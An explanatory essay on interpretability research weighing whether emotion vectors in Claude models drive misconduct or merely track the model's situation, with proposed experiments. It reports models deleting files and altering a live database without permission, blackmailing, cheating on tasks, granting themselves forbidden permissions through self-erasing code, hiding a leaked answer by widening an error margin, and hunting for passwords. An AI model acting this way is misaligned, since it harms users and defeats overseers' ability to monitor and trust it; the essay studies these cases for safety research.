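Emotion vectors could stand in for the situation because of how researchers make them. Although every emotion had the same story topics, the storyteller could still invent different circumstances for each. David, the desperate tenant on his way to the pawn shop, has almost no money left. A calm tenant with the same eviction notice might have savings and somewhere else to go. Averaging over such stories would mix the emotion with how many options the character has.

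### What happened in Mythos Preview

Peiris draws mainly on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic's researchers collected records of coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. They cut off each record just before the destructive act and had an earlier version of the model, which did such things more often, continue from there.

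Steering the model towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more destructive, while steering it towards frustration and paranoia made it less so. Without steering, readings for pleasant emotions were also higher, on average, just before destructive acts than before the model stopped to think.

This looks like the reverse of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, since calm made that model less likely to blackmail or cheat. The results may differ because the kinds of misconduct differ. Deleting a user's files can be a thoughtless mistake, and the model was less likely to do it when it wrote out its reasoning first. The pleasant vectors made it do this less often, and the unpleasant ones more often. Blackmail takes planning, so more reasoning may not prevent it.

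Anthropic compares the effect of the unpleasant vectors with the way people ruminate when they feel bad. But vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which are personality traits rather than emotions, also increased deliberation and reduced destructive acts. Peiris infers that paranoia and perfectionism both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context, and that this context is what changes its behaviour.

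The system card also reports that Mythos Preview's "desperate" and "frustrated" readings rose when it repeatedly failed at a task, and in some cases they were high before it cheated. In one case, the model's coding tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model rewrote its apology. Anthropic only took readings, so these cases don't show that the vectors caused any of the behaviour.

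In another case, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose while the model was stuck and fell once it decided to prove only a trivial version, with some variables set to zero. The reading rose again when the model doubted this plan. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented its proof, which was wrong. Peiris thinks the readings followed the model's situation, from having no way forward to having one.

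Peiris's third piece of evidence is about concealment. In one session, an earlier version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that then erased itself. In another, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic examined both sessions with a sparse autoencoder and found activity in directions associated with deception and avoiding suspicion. The system card doesn't give emotion readings for either session.

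The strongest argument for Peiris's hypothesis is that it explains all three kinds of misconduct by the model's situation. A model with no way forward looks for a shortcut, a model with a clear path and the right tools goes ahead, and a model that has broken a rule hides it. On the emotional account, desperation causes the first, pleasant feelings cause the second, and the third may not involve emotion.

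### How strong the case against emotions is

The results conflict with the simple view that unpleasant emotions are all good or all bad for a model's behaviour. They conflict less with the view that each emotion has its own effects. For example, a paranoid person checks everything, while a desperate person might take any way out. Sonnet 4.5's "nervous" vector seems to fit this second view, since subtracting it removed some of the model's moral reservations. Peiris replies that the emotional account becomes hard to refute if every result can be explained by a different emotion. That is a fair objection, but it applies equally to explanations based on the situation when researchers name the situation after seeing what the model did.

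Researchers could deal with both problems by collecting predictions before running the experiment. One group of people could rate how each of a hundred emotions would affect someone's tendency to cheat or double-check their work. Another group could rate how constrained or closely watched a person with each emotion usually is. Researchers could then steer a model with each emotion's vector and compare the effects with both sets of ratings. The explanation whose ratings better predicted the effects would have stronger support.

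The wrong proof isn't good evidence against functional emotions either. Peiris calls satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous on the emotional account because the model has achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, because their emotions depend on what they believe.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the model's writing should have looked desperate. It did in the blackmail test, and in the adding task a person could cheat out of desperation and still write tidy code. Peiris adds that steering with "desperate" changed the tone of the model's output but not what it did. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the adding task, where steering made the model cheat far more often but hardly changed its tone.

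The findings on preferences support Peiris better. In the Mythos Preview card, emotion readings on tasks that models preferred were consistently related to arousal, but only weakly and inconsistently to valence. Anthropic's researchers also found a direction that responds to complicated intellectual tasks and correlated with the model's preferences at 0.47. It was more similar to the "stimulated" and "inspired" vectors than to any other emotion vectors. A researcher who had only the emotion vectors could mistake the model's representation of an interesting task for one of being inspired.

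Steering can't settle the question, because even a large effect doesn't show what a direction represents. For example, Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use, and Anthropic found that a direction for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Subtracting that direction made the model less likely to search, because it no longer considered doing so. Adding enough of it also made the model less likely to search, because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the direction represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. Someone who had only added or only subtracted the direction could easily have misunderstood it.

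### Where emotions and situations overlap

The two hypotheses may overlap more than they appear to. If emotions follow from appraisals, a person who sees a disaster coming and almost no way to prevent it meets most of the conditions for desperation. If Claude represents its situation in those terms, an appraisal theorist could say that Peiris has described part of desperation rather than an alternative to it.

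Psychologists also distinguish an appraisal from the facts being appraised. Two tenants with the same savings and eviction notice may judge their prospects differently. Peiris's list includes facts, such as how many actions are available, and things closer to judgements, such as how severe a constraint is. If the "desperate" vector tracked the number of available actions regardless of what the character thought of them, that would favour Peiris's view. If it tracked the character's judgement, appraisal theory and functional emotions would both explain the result.

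In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Ala Tak and colleagues looked for appraisals inside language models to study how the models infer people's emotions. According to Wang and colleagues, Tak's team used classifiers based on appraisal theory to read emotions from activations, then tried to repair the model's processing one layer at a time, but the effects were unstable across layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that emotion may depend on many layers working together.

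Tak's study therefore gives some evidence of a link between appraisals and emotions in a model's activations. But it concerns how models recognise emotions in text, so it leaves open whether a model's appraisal of its own situation, such as a failing test, affects what the model does next.

### Tests that could separate them

#### Emotion readings during concealment

Peiris's main proposal is to measure emotion vectors during the two concealment sessions. If the directions for deception were highly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, emotion vectors alone would be a poor way to monitor for concealment. That result wouldn't show that emotions are irrelevant to cheating, since people can lie calmly. In the session with the self-erasing code, a tool that describes activations in words produced the phrase "escalating excitement" for the planning phase. Peiris suggests checking whether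 emotion readings persisted from that phase into the cover-up.

Researchers could also measure how much of a deception direction lies within the space of emotion vectors. If f is that direction and Pf is the part of it inside the space, the share is

‖Pf‖² / ‖f‖²

The 171 emotion vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. As a baseline, a random direction in a space of 4,608 dimensions would have, on average, nearly 4% of its squared length in that span. Anthropic reports only that the emotion vectors most similar to the direction for risky code, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with it. The overlap with the whole set could still be larger, because many small similarities can add up.

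In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model seems to be aware that its destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. This suggests that the model represents what kind of act it is committing, as Peiris would expect. To compare the two hypotheses, researchers would also need to measure the emotion vectors at the same moments.

#### Order in time

Peiris also suggests examining the cheating sessions with a sparse autoencoder. If directions associated with reward hacking became active before or at the same time as the "desperate" vector, Peiris would conclude that desperation only accompanies the situation.

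The order of events can't show this by itself. Appraisal theorists expect the evaluation of a situation to come before the emotion, and the emotion could still affect what happens next. The possibilities are

- situation → desperation → cheating
- situation → desperation, and separately situation → cheating

The situation comes first whether the "desperate" vector drives cheating or only stands in for the situation. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could let the model fail its tests while holding the vector's reading at its earlier level. Suppose failure normally raises the rate of cheating from 10% to 60%, but only to 20% when the reading is held fixed. Then 40 of the 50 percentage points depend on the vector. If cheating still rises to 60%, the vector probably wasn't needed.

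#### Changing the emotion but not the situation

The "desperate" vector may itself contain information about the situation, so even this experiment could give a misleading answer. Researchers could reduce the problem with four sets of stories, in which a character has few or many options and is either desperate or calm. If FD is the average activation for few options and desperate, MC for many options and calm, and so on, then

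v_emotion = ½[(FD − FC) + (MD − MC)]

v_situation = ½[(FD − MD) + (FC − MC)]

The researchers could then scale both vectors to the same length and steer a model with each as it attempts an impossible programming task. If only v_situation increased cheating, Peiris's explanation would be much more convincing. If v_emotion increased it too, the number of options couldn't be the whole explanation.

Stories about a desperate character with many options are the difficult ones, because such a person may believe there is no way out. The researchers would therefore also need to match the characters' beliefs. For example, two characters could both know they have one option left, with one desperate and the other resigned. If a vector made from that difference still increased cheating, the situation alone would not easily explain the increase.
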